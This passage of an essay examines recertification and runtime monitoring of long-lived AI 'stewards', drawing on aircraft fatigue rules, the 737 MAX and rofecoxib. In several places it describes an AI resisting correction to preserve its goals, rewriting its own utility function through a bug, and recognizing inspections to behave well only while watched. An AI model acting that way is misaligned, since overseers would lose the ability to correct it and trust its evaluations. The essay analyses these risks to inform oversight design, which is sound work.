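# Continuous recertification and runtime monitoring of long-lived AI systems

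## What a certificate says about an AI system, and how it can lapse

Certification is a formal finding, at a stated time and on stated evidence, that a system meets a requirement. Aviation authorities certify airliners before they carry passengers, medicines regulators approve drugs before doctors prescribe them, and developers and outside auditors now make comparable findings about AI systems. Recertification is a new finding that renews, narrows or withdraws an earlier certificate because time has passed or something has changed. Runtime monitoring is checking a system while it works, either as well as or instead of examining it beforehand.

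Recertification and runtime monitoring are older than AI, and AI makes them harder. An airframe wears out, but it doesn't learn or help design its replacement. An AI system that auditors trust today may run for decades, during which its developers will retrain it, and it will accumulate memories and may modify itself. How much auditors can still rely on today's certificate by then depends first on what it certifies.

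A certificate states that a particular system met a particular requirement, on particular evidence, as of a date, which is less than people tend to assume. For an AI model, "the system" means one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the instructions, tools and memory it had when the inspectors tested it. The requirement might be that it accepts shutdown, or that it refuses to help build weapons, and a model can meet one and fail the other. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) uses a precise form of certificate, in which the evaluator chooses in advance a failure rate to rule out and an acceptable chance of wrongly certifying a system that fails that often. A pass means that such a system would rarely have been certified. It does not give the probability that this system is safe, and it covers only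 the tasks and conditions behind the evidence. If the testing budget runs out before the system is certified, the result is inconclusive rather than a fail.

### Stewards, and the quarrel over handing decisions to AI

The stakes are highest for a steward, an AI system that holds lasting authority over a society's important decisions on the grounds that it will use that authority well. Robert Dahl used the term "guardianship" for an older form of this idea, rule by people of superior knowledge, and objected that no identifiable group had ever shown the competence it demands. Rost (2026) observes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, might seem to supply the knowledge. This raises the question of whether Dahl's objection was only about human shortcomings.

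The fiduciary theory is the most favorable to a steward of those Rost surveys. It does not require people to choose who governs them, but the arrangement must serve their interests and they must be able to revoke it. Joseph Raz's account of authority could also permit a steward, though only narrowly. An authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already had reason to do, and they may judge that from its track record without understanding its reasoning. Both accounts require people who can keep judging the steward. A society that certified its steward once and never checked again would have no grounds for revoking the arrangement. Philip Pettit sets a stricter standard, since he holds that even a perfectly benevolent ruler dominates people who have no effective way to contest its decisions. A certificate of good values alone would not satisfy him.

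In November 2026 this idea led to a public quarrel. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will and in many cases should hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited people familiar with internal discussions. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less, if at all, once statistics show that the machine drives more safely. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" society will want to turn decisions over to AI. Elsewhere Amodei had allowed that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody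 should accept a "handover" of society. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already named the expectation in an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He told Mills that it is extremely common in AI safety circles, and that only some of those who hold it think it is a good thing.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to attribute such a view to him. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished AI that governs a society from AI that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In the longer extract in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that the case against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI, even if autocrats decide faster or better. Axios stood by its report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had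 called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". At the end of the month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

So neither chief executive publicly advocates a steward. But Amodei's distinction matters less for certification than for legitimacy, where it matters a good deal. A system that assigns hospital beds across a country for thirty years is completing a task, and its certificate goes out of date just as a governor's would. The comparison with cars has a similar gap, because the safety statistics apply to the software that drove those miles on those roads, and the next version needs its own.

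### How a certified system can change

The obvious way for a certificate to lapse is through retraining. When developers update a model to fix faults or add skills, the result is, strictly speaking, a system that nobody has certified, and the update sometimes has measurable side effects on other behaviour. Memory is a less obvious cause because the weights stay the same. A model that reads its own notes, past conversations and stored files before it acts may act differently as they accumulate, and researchers have measured drift without any retraining.

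A certificate can also lapse because a system reflects on its own goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, points out that designers may bury a system's goals implicitly in a complicated algorithm. A system able to reason about its own future has reason to make those goals explicit, since later versions of itself will need them as a guide, and to decide how to weigh conflicting goals. The clarified goals may not match those that inspectors had inferred from its behaviour. Guarding against this is awkward because most people would want a steward to think about its values.

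Self-modification includes more than a program editing its own code. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, also count indirect means, such as influencing the human operator or the development of a future AI. An AI influencing its successors is no longer a remote possibility. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that Claude made over 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and that each new version directly accelerates work on the next. Amodei conceded in the same week that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. Omohundro doubted that barriers would hold against a capable system with a reason to change itself, because a system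 locked out of its own code could build a proxy to run the altered computation.

All four routes can produce value drift, meaning a change after inspection in what a system in effect aims at or will refuse to do. A certificate can also lapse without drift, when the system stays the same but the conditions around it change. Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024) discuss a delivery robot in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* and find it implausible that one set of standards could suit all cities for any useful length of time. Streets and laws change, and people use the robot in ways its inspectors never tried.

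### Ways of looking again

Institutions that worry about lapsed certificates have a handful of regimes to choose from, and each has its own blind spot.

| Regime | When somebody looks again | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One-time certification | Never, unless someone reopens the case | Everything after the date |
| Expiry date | When a set period or amount of use runs out | Change between one date and the next |
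| Event-triggered review | After a named event, such as retraining or an accident | Change that no event announces, such as the slow growth of memory |
| Continuous monitoring | All the time, through automatic checks on the system in use | Anything the checks do not measure |
| Tripwire | When a condition fixed in advance sets off a stop, a restriction or a new review | Harm that stays below the threshold |

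These regimes can be combined. Bakirtzis and colleagues propose "dynamic certification", in which a system starts with narrow permissions and overseers widen, narrow or revoke them as evidence comes in. A drone might start with daylight flights over farmland and later be allowed to fly over towns or at night, once its record supports it. They note that medicine already works somewhat like this, since regulators usually approve a new drug for a narrow use and extend the approval later. The scheme assumes that good behaviour inside the narrow permissions predicts good behaviour just outside them. That seems fair for a drone's navigation, but it is much less certain for a system whose opportunities to misbehave grow with its permissions.

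### A toy model of drift and inspection

Some arithmetic shows what time does to a certificate. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

Call a system sound if it meets its requirement. Suppose it passes inspection, and the chance that it really is sound on that day is p. Suppose also that sound systems drift at a constant rate of λ a year and never drift back. The chance that the system is still sound after t years is then

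p · e^(−λt)

With p = 0.95, λ = 0.02 (about one chance in fifty each year) and t = 50, this comes to about 0.35. A perfect first inspection, with p = 1, would raise it only to 0.37. The quality of that inspection matters most early on, since drift takes about two and a half years to add as much doubt as the 5% that remained after the inspection. Small risks from routine updates are enough to produce a 2% annual rate. A system updated every month, or 600 times in fifty years, reaches that rate if each update has a one-in-600 chance of causing drift.

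Suppose the inspectors return every T years and each visit catches a drifted system with probability d. Drift begins on average halfway between visits, so the first chance to catch it comes after T/2 years. Each miss adds T years, and the expected number of misses is 1/d − 1, so drift lasts T(1/d − 1/2) years on average before anyone finds it. If each visit catches half of drifted systems, drift lasts an average of 1.5 years with yearly visits and 1.5 months with monthly visits. Frequent visits can make up for even very poor inspection, since monthly visits that catch one drifted system in nineteen find drift about as quickly as yearly visits that catch half.

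That last result is questionable because it assumes that inspections are independent, so a drifted system that passed in March is as likely to pass in April as any other drifted system. If a drifted system that passes one inspection would instead pass all similar ones, this kind of inspection would never detect half of all drift, however often it was repeated. The table gives the probability that a system is sound in year 50, assuming that inspectors immediately repair any drift they find.

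| Checks after the first inspection | Chance that the system is sound in year 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| Yearly, catching half, each visit independent | About 0.97 |
| Monthly, catching half, each visit independent | Above 0.99 |
| Any frequency, but whatever passes once always passes | At most 0.58 |

The ceiling of 0.58 comes from undetectable drift that builds up at 1% a year, on top of the 5% of systems that were unsound from the start and keep passing. Real inspections presumably fall somewhere between the extremes. Misses will tend to repeat when inspectors reuse the same tests, when the drift is in an area the tests skip, or when the system can tell an inspection from ordinary work. A different kind of inspection then helps more than more frequent inspections. If a second method caught half of what the first can never detect, the ceiling would rise to about 0.76.

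It is hard to judge in advance how different two methods really are. Rost identifies a political version of this problem. Legislative oversight, judicial review and public transparency hold existing expert bodies to account, and each can catch what another misses. Rost argues that these checks begin to fail together when the governor is far more capable than the governed, because they all depend on the same human ability to understand what the governor is doing.

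The constants may also change over time. Drift may come in bursts after updates or speed up with age, and d may fall over the years if inspectors understand less and so catch less on each visit. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

### The case for a single deep inspection

When repeated inspections tend to miss the same problems, there is some reason to inspect once and very thoroughly instead. Inspectors can then take a system out of service for months, study its internals and bring in specialists who would be too expensive to hire every month. Concentrating the trials in one inspection also gives it more statistical power. Singh calculates that ruling out a failure rate one percentage point above a reference rate of 45% takes nearly 23,000 trials on average, and that the number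 grows with the inverse square of the margin. If the same trials were spread over fifty yearly inspections, each could rule out only a rate about seven points above the reference.

Inspecting more deeply does nothing about the following fifty years, so the policy also needs a reason to think that λ is close to zero. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, supplied one. He argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification, a utility function being a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much the agent wants them. An agent chooses actions by how well they serve its present goals. Changing those goals is itself an action, and it nearly always scores badly because the agent would then spend its future pursuing something else. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, illustrates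 this with an AI that wants to make paperclips and considers preserving ecosystems instead. It decides by asking which choice leads to more paperclips. The same reasoning is encouraging for an agent with good values, because it implies that the agent will want to keep them and that the inspectors should put all their resources into getting p right.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns the argument into a theorem, which makes its conditions explicit. In the paper's models, the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. In its example of a failure, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug in its text interface and uses it to rewrite its own utility function so that every outcome gets the top score. The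 change is perfect when judged by the new function, and the agent only has to make sure that nobody reverses it.

The argument for inspecting once therefore assumes that the system starts with correct values and correctly foresees the effects of changing itself. If the first assumption is wrong and inspectors pass a system with the wrong values, it would defend them as firmly as it would correct ones, because goal preservation protects whatever goals a system has. The tendency that makes a single certificate plausible would thus make a mistaken one very hard to undo, and a steward that resists correction is not revocable in the sense that fiduciary theory requires.

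Tětek and colleagues calculate how much value an agent with a small flaw can lose in the worst case. If its values or its beliefs about the world are slightly wrong, the possible loss stays fixed over time. If it instead chooses imperfectly, sometimes taking an option up to ε worse than the best one, the possible loss after t steps grows as ε/γ^(t−1) until there is nothing left to lose. Here γ, a number below 1, is the discount factor, the weight the agent puts on value one step ahead compared with value now. The loss grows because an agent that tolerates errors worth ε today will accept a change to itself that causes a larger loss far in the future, if discounting reduces that loss to less than ε in today's terms.

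With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent can attain at most 100. If its values are slightly wrong, it loses at most 2, however long it runs. If it chooses imperfectly, it can lose up to about 1.5 after 500 steps and the whole 100 by about step 920, so an inspection at step 500 might find very little wrong. These bounds apply to agents that can modify themselves without limit and have no operators to correct them, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every such agent will lose this much. But no real system chooses perfectly, and their result removes the guarantee needed to justify relying on a single inspection.

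Omohundro himself listed exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use, if storing them takes substantial resources, or it might adopt a desire for retribution to deter an opponent. He thought the deletion case unlikely, but both are worth considering for a steward that has to last for decades and may have rivals. Häggström adds the case of an agent that changes its goal because a stronger agent threatens it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions the wider family of arguments to which this argument belongs. It disputes the claim that agents will seek to preserve themselves, because what helps with some goal need not help with the whole set of goals an agent has. The same objection seems to apply to goal preservation. Even where the argument for goal preservation holds, it covers only changes that the agent foresees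 and chooses, which excludes retraining by developers and the unnoticed effects of memory and a changing world.

Singh proved that a finite assessment, however strict, cannot by itself limit behaviour that begins after observation ends. This is another limit on what deeper assessment can achieve, and it does not depend on how agents treat their goals.

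## Continuing airworthiness: fatigue limits and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner may fly for thirty years on a design that regulators approved before it carried any passengers. Much can happen in that time that the approval did not cover, and aviation authorities deal with it through a system called continuing airworthiness.

In the United States, the first approval is a type certificate, a finding by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a design meets its safety standards. Each airline then maintains its aircraft under a program that the FAA approves. The program includes a list of airworthiness limitations, and nobody may legally fly an aircraft that breaches one. Pilots and mechanics log the faults they find, and serious ones reach the manufacturer and the FAA. If the FAA decides that a fault found in one aircraft is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design, it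 issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, modify or operate the aircraft differently. The public can usually comment first, but in an emergency the FAA skips that step. As a last resort, the FAA can ground a whole fleet until it allows the aircraft to fly again.

Most continuing airworthiness work is reactive. In its *Aging Airplane Program* rule (2010), which introduced limits on the service life of airframes, the FAA acknowledged that it issues directives only after it has found an unsafe condition. The rule responded to a kind of fatigue damage that people tended to find too late.

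### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On April 28, 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying from Hilo to Honolulu at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore away. The rush of air swept a flight attendant out of the cabin. The captain landed on Maui, and the other 94 people on board survived, eight of them with serious injuries. Werfelman (2011) recounts in *Crackdown on Fatigue* that one passenger had noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but told nobody.

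The aircraft had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours, an average of about 24 minutes each. Short flights wear out a fuselage in fewer hours, because each flight pressurizes and depressurizes the cabin once, whatever its length. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, blamed Aloha's maintenance program for failing to detect the damage and the FAA for failing to evaluate that program properly. Those findings implied that the remedy was better inspection, and some airlines were still making that argument twenty years later.

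Later discoveries weakened the argument. The Aloha fuselage had widespread fatigue damage, which means that a structure has so many cracks at once that it no longer has the strength the regulations require. The cracks may form in a single part, such as along a row of rivet holes, or in neighboring parts, such as adjacent frames. At first each crack is too small for inspectors to find reliably. Then the cracks join up, and the structure can fail before the next inspection.

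Mechanics found several later cases of fatigue damage by luck. In 2003, a mechanic preparing a 737 for painting found cracks that had joined over as much as 10 inches. In 2005, missing fasteners on a 747 led mechanics to a severed frame. Other cases caused failures in flight. A DC-9 lost cabin pressure at 25,000 feet in 2003, and between 1994 and 2002 three firefighting aircraft broke up when their wings failed, killing all eight crew members. Between 1988 and 2010, the FAA issued about 100 directives on this kind of damage, roughly a quarter of them too urgent to wait for public comment. The directives ordered inspections, but the FAA later replaced most of them with wider inspections or compulsory modifications because the original inspections had not been enough.

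### Why the FAA chose an expiry date

Engineers know how a structure fatigues only up to the amount of use their tests and analyses cover. Beyond that point, damage becomes more likely with every flight and is certain if the aircraft flies long enough. Regulators normally respond to growing doubt by ordering more frequent inspections. That works only if inspectors can detect the damage for some time before it becomes dangerous, and the FAA concluded that this period is too short to rely on for widespread fatigue damage.

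Fatigue is close to the worst case in the previous section's toy model, because an aircraft with hidden cracks will probably keep passing inspections until the cracks join.

The FAA therefore required a limit on aircraft use that does not depend on what inspectors find. This limit of validity is the number of flights, flight hours or both for which the manufacturer has shown that widespread fatigue damage will not occur. Operators must stop flying an aircraft when it reaches the limit, even if it has just passed an inspection, unless the FAA has approved a higher one.

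The FAA had first proposed the name "initial operational limit". Boeing and other industry members of an advisory group objected that the limit marks where engineers' knowledge of the structure's behavior ends, and the FAA adopted their term. The distinction mattered when Boeing and Northwest Airlines complained that a limit set before a model had been in service long would be erroneous. The FAA replied that an early limit might well be lower than a later one but would not be an error, since a limit depends on what engineers know when they set it.

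In its guidance on the rule, *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011), the FAA accepts that a properly maintained airplane could in theory fly indefinitely. But the list of necessary maintenance tasks grows as the airplane ages, and engineers can write it only for ages they have studied. Without a limit, they would need evidence for an indefinite life. Appointing a steward without a fixed term would likewise require evidence for an indefinite period of service.

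### Setting and extending a limit

Most of the evidence for a new aircraft model comes from tests in which engineers load a full-size airframe, or its major sections, as flight would. The tests should cover at least twice the proposed limit, so a limit of 60,000 flights requires at least 120,000 simulated flights. Manufacturers must support the tests with analysis, and they can add service records and findings from dismantling heavily used aircraft.

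These tests take years, and the FAA lets airlines start flying a new model before testing is finished. Until then, no aircraft may exceed half the number of cycles that the test airframe has completed. If the test airframe has completed 30,000 cycles, the limit is 15,000, and it rises as the test continues. This resembles the dynamic certification that Bakirtzis and colleagues propose, in which permissions widen as evidence comes in, except that here the test airframe has always completed at least twice as many cycles as any aircraft carrying passengers.

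The evidence for older models is less complete. Manufacturers had tested fuselages much more than wings, and the FAA accepts service history as evidence for parts with little test data. Before 1998, no rule specified how manufacturers should choose a "design service goal", the working life they planned for. The FAA noted that sales and marketing had often influenced that figure more than engineering data.

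Anyone may apply to extend a limit, but the applicant must meet the same standard of proof as for the original limit. Any maintenance that the longer life depends on becomes a condition of the extension. Airlines wanted the public to have a say in these decisions. The FAA refused because it regards an extension as a finding that an aircraft meets an existing standard. It also reasoned that denying an extension creates no danger when the aircraft stays on the ground. Airlines and manufacturers doubted that any single operator would have the necessary data, and in practice the FAA expects operators to work with the manufacturer.

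The rule might not have stopped flight 243. If the manufacturer sets no limit, the default for that generation of 737 is 75,000 flights, which the Aloha aircraft had exceeded by nearly 15,000. But some manufacturers told the FAA that for certain models they expected to set limits 33% to 180% above the design service goal. A limit 33% above 75,000 would be just under 100,000 flights, and the Aloha aircraft would have been within it. Its safety would then have depended on the inspections and modifications needed to support the higher limit.

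The final rule also leaves out most repairs and alterations, which the FAA had proposed to cover. Europe's aviation regulator argued that certain repairs should be included in the evaluation when a limit is extended, because their risk grows with age. Other rules partly cover repairs, but an old aircraft may still differ in places from the structure engineers evaluated.

### Objections and costs

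Several airlines and trade groups asked the FAA to withdraw or postpone the rule. Some pointed out that no catastrophic accident since Aloha was directly attributable to widespread fatigue damage. Lynden Air Cargo doubted that operators would have the same incentive to look after an aircraft with 1,000 hours left as one with 20,000. The FAA answered that the duty to maintain an aircraft does not weaken with age, and that airlines had always retired aircraft and generally kept them safe until then.

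The estimates of costs and benefits changed enormously between the proposal and the final rule. The dollar figures are present values.

| | Proposal, 2006 | Final rule, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $360 million | $3.6 million |
| Benefit | $809 million | $4.8 million |
| Aircraft forced to retire | 27 in the first year | 1 in twenty years |
| Main benefit counted | Accidents prevented | Less disruption from emergency directives |

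The cost fell a hundredfold partly because the FAA dropped the requirements on repairs and many old aircraft had since retired, and partly because manufacturers now planned higher limits. The FAA left the cost of the maintenance needed to reach those limits to later directives, so the $3.6 million covers only the one early retirement. It valued preventing a single accident at between $20 million and $680 million but did not count this as a benefit of the rule, because earlier measures made it hard to say that the rule itself would prevent one.

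The rule was cheap mainly because airlines retire most aircraft for economic reasons well before the limit. It affected 4,198 US-registered aircraft, according to Werfelman, and the FAA expected it to force only one out of service. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the effects of an expiry date on a society that had come to depend on a steward, because withdrawal itself might do serious harm.

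### The 737 MAX between two crashes

Unlike fatigue damage, which builds up over a working life, the 737 MAX's fault was present from the start. The FAA certified the aircraft on March 8, 2017, by amending a type certificate first issued in 1967. The new model included software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. At Boeing's request, the FAA had agreed to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual. Much of what follows comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an eighteen-month investigation.

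On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit as a passenger, recognized the problem and advised the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, the tail surface that MCAS moves. They did so using the cutout switches and landed safely. The captain logged the warnings but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had saved the flight. The following day, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

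On November 7, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive requiring crews to follow the existing runaway stabilizer procedure if the stabilizer moved without being commanded to and any of a list of warnings appeared. The FAA had removed a mention of MCAS from a draft. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator the following August, told the committee that naming a system that was missing from the pilots' documents might have confused a crew in an emergency, and that recognizing a runaway stabilizer mattered more than troubleshooting MCAS. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She wrote that the signs of an MCAS failure differed considerably from those of an ordinary runaway, and that pilots who did not understand MCAS would be slower to diagnose it. Boeing described the system to airlines on November 10, after many had asked for information.

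On December 3 the FAA completed a quantitative analysis of the remaining risk. It assumed that 1% of crews would fail to respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake, and projected that if Boeing never corrected the software, there would be about 15 fatal accidents and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of a fleet expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. The FAA expected a correction by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

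Rough arithmetic, not part of the FAA's analysis, suggests why officials might have found this acceptable. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for thirty years, 15 accidents amount to one per 9,600 aircraft-years. At its March 2019 size of 387 aircraft, the fleet would fly about 225 aircraft-years in the seven months to July, so the chance of another crash before the correction would be about one in forty. If 10% of crews failed instead of 1%, it would be closer to one in four.

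There were reasons to doubt the 1%. The MAX had been in service for seventeen months before the first crash, and its fleet had grown to about 240, so it had flown at most 340 aircraft-years. At that rate, the directive would have had to cut the risk nearly thirtyfold for the projection to hold, though one crash is weak evidence of a rate. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had also taken more than ten seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance allowed about four seconds. The committee's staff found no record that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA.

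The FAA and Boeing both defended their decisions. The FAA told FlightGlobal, a trade publication, that such analyses are among several tools it regularly uses, and that another of them had supported the November directive. Dickson said the December analysis was meant to help determine how quickly Boeing should have to correct MCAS. Boeing said that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that the timetable for the new software followed the established process. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee staff that pilots are part of the system and that regulators rely on them to do certain things.

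The committee's staff called the decision a gamble with the public's safety. They criticized Bahrami for being unfamiliar with the details of the December analysis, and the FAA for declining to say who else had known about it. They also cited a draft FAA review from February 2019, which found that Boeing had broken no rules in certifying MCAS. Boeing may well have been right that it followed established process, but that is a weak defense if the process itself was at fault, as the staff concluded.

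On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed six minutes after takeoff. All 157 people aboard died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346. By March 12 authorities in China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the aircraft, but the FAA said that evening that its review gave no basis for doing so. The next morning Boeing showed Bahrami data from the two flights side by side. It also reported that, according to a part found in the wreckage, the wing flaps had been retracted, as they must be for MCAS to activate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

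Under the fatigue rule, an aircraft that reaches its limit of validity is grounded until somebody shows that it can safely fly further. The burden of proof was reversed for the MAX, which kept flying until somebody showed that it was unsafe. The difference is partly justified, because airlines can plan for a fatigue limit years ahead, while a sudden grounding disrupts travel worldwide. But by March 12 the FAA already knew that MCAS had contributed to one crash and that the correction was not yet in place. Foreign regulators had no better data and decided that this was enough to ground the aircraft.

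### A regulator that depended on the manufacturer

Boeing supplied the evidence that led the FAA to ground the MAX, and its employees had also done much of the certification work. Under delegated certification, the FAA can authorize a manufacturer's staff to check designs against the regulations on its behalf. The agency has done this for more than fifty years, and regulators in other countries do the same. There is a good case for delegation because the FAA has limited staff and the manufacturer's engineers know the product. In principle, the FAA delegates well-understood, low-risk work and keeps its own experts for whatever is new or critical to safety.

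Although MCAS was new, it received too little scrutiny. An international panel of regulators found that separate groups at the FAA had received fragments of information about it, which made it difficult for anyone to see the system's implications. According to the committee's staff, Boeing employees acting for the FAA did not always pass on important safety information, because no rule required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these employees reported "undue pressure". In a 2020 survey of the FAA's own aircraft certification staff, 54% said that the agency did not delegate appropriately. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favor.

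The two problems need different remedies. Rules can protect employees from pressure by managers and let a regulator demand information, but they can't give the regulator's staff the knowledge to recognize a dangerous design when the manufacturer's engineers have missed the danger. AI regulators would face both problems, as well as the question of who pays the auditors. The lack of knowledge would be worse with a steward that understood its own workings better than anyone outside it.

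Closer examination during the grounding turned up faults that had played no part in the crashes. In January 2020 the flight computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly with revised software that had shown no such problem in simulators. In April Boeing said it had to correct two more software faults, one of which could cause a runaway stabilizer independently of MCAS. The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once per event, and the FAA had required simulator training for MAX pilots. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegated certification but required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gave the FAA approval over the individual employees who act on its behalf.

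### How far the comparison with AI goes

The fatigue rule is the more attractive model for AI, but it depends on conditions that AI does not meet. Fatigue has a natural measure of age, because each flight puts a roughly predictable load on the structure, and a test rig can apply those loads much faster than an airline can. Singh's proof about finite assessments is less of an obstacle for aircraft, because engineers have physical grounds to expect the fleet to crack much as the test airframe did. Nobody has established a comparable measure for value drift. Years, updates, decisions and stored memories are candidates, but no known law relates any of them to a change in values. The FAA's two-to-one margin, applied literally, would require a hundred years of testing for a steward with a fifty-year term. Simulation could shorten that only if the system behaved in simulation as it would in office.

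Airlines also fly many aircraft of each model, and problems in the most heavily used ones show engineers what to expect in the others. Thousands of copies of a widely used AI model may not provide the same early warning, because identical copies share their faults and the same unusual situation could trigger those faults in all of them at once. That risk is closer to MCAS than to metal fatigue. If a single AI steward ran a country's institutions, there would be no older counterpart to learn from.

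An aircraft also does not respond to being inspected. Its cracks are hard to find because they are small, and a better instrument may find them. A capable AI system, however, might recognize an inspection and behave well until it was over. It might even treat an approaching expiry date as a reason to act before that date. Lynden worried about careless owners in the last 1,000 hours, and with AI that worry would extend to the system itself.

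In some respects, the 737 MAX is a closer match to AI systems than metal fatigue is. Its fault lay in software, appeared only under certain conditions and became deadly partly because Boeing had misjudged how pilots would react. The case also shows the limits of continuing oversight. Five weeks after the first accident and three months before the second, the FAA had a projection of 15 crashes but decided that it did not justify grounding the fleet.

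Aviation's rules for software do not transfer easily either. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that developers of the most critical software must trace every requirement through to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Aviation bodies accept that this does not work for neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from code written to meet a requirement. Zietsman is promoting a framework for the documents that govern AI systems, which borrows from the rules on software tools used in certification. Under those rules, a tool that moves to a new environment loses its approval unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, it must be approved again, and the extent of the new approval depends on what the change affects.

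This arrangement requires a regulator to decide in advance that the developer, not the public, must produce the evidence when conditions change. It does not require a law of fatigue or a large fleet. Producing that evidence for an AI system would still be difficult, because the developer would have to show that the system behaves equivalently in situations nobody has yet tested.

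## Drug surveillance after approval: the case of rofecoxib

Medicines regulators approve most drugs on the basis of trials in a few thousand people or fewer, without requiring tests in every situation in which doctors will prescribe them. In post-market surveillance, regulators then collect and analyze evidence of harm among the far larger number of people who take the drugs after approval. One of the best-known failures of this surveillance involved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004 and that raised the risk of heart attack and stroke.

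### What approval trials can miss

Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none of them suffers liver failure. If the true risk is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The trials therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any risk above about 1 in 1,000, but they could easily have missed a smaller one. By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n patients, its risk could still be as high as about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero.

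Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan built this limit into their common standard for drugs that people take for years. Under ICH's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), about 1,500 people should have taken such a drug before approval, at least 100 of them for a year. By the rule of three, finding no cases of a harm among 1,500 people can rule out a risk above 1 in 500, but finding none among 100 people can rule out only a one-year risk above 3%. The guideline states that trials are not expected to characterize harms rarer than 1 in 1,000.

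Recent trials are often smaller. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers 498 medicines approved in the European Union between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people studied was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for those with orphan status, which mostly treat rare diseases. The overall median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onward.

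The rule of three works only for harms that almost never happen without the drug. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* calculated that if none of 1,250 patients developed liver problems, a rate above 2.4 per 1,000 could be ruled out. But it expected about 16 cases among these patients even without the drug, so it added a comparison group.

An increase in heart attacks is harder to detect because heart attacks are already common. If 0.5% of patients would have one in a given year and a drug doubles that to 1%, a trial needs about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Merck's evidence at approval covered about 5,000 patients on rofecoxib in total and showed no increase in heart attacks.

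### From approval to withdrawal

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved rofecoxib in May 1999 after a priority review, because the drug promised pain relief with fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. Merck then ran a trial called VIGOR to confirm that advantage. It gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. Rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach and bowel complications. But 0.5% of the patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, according to Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

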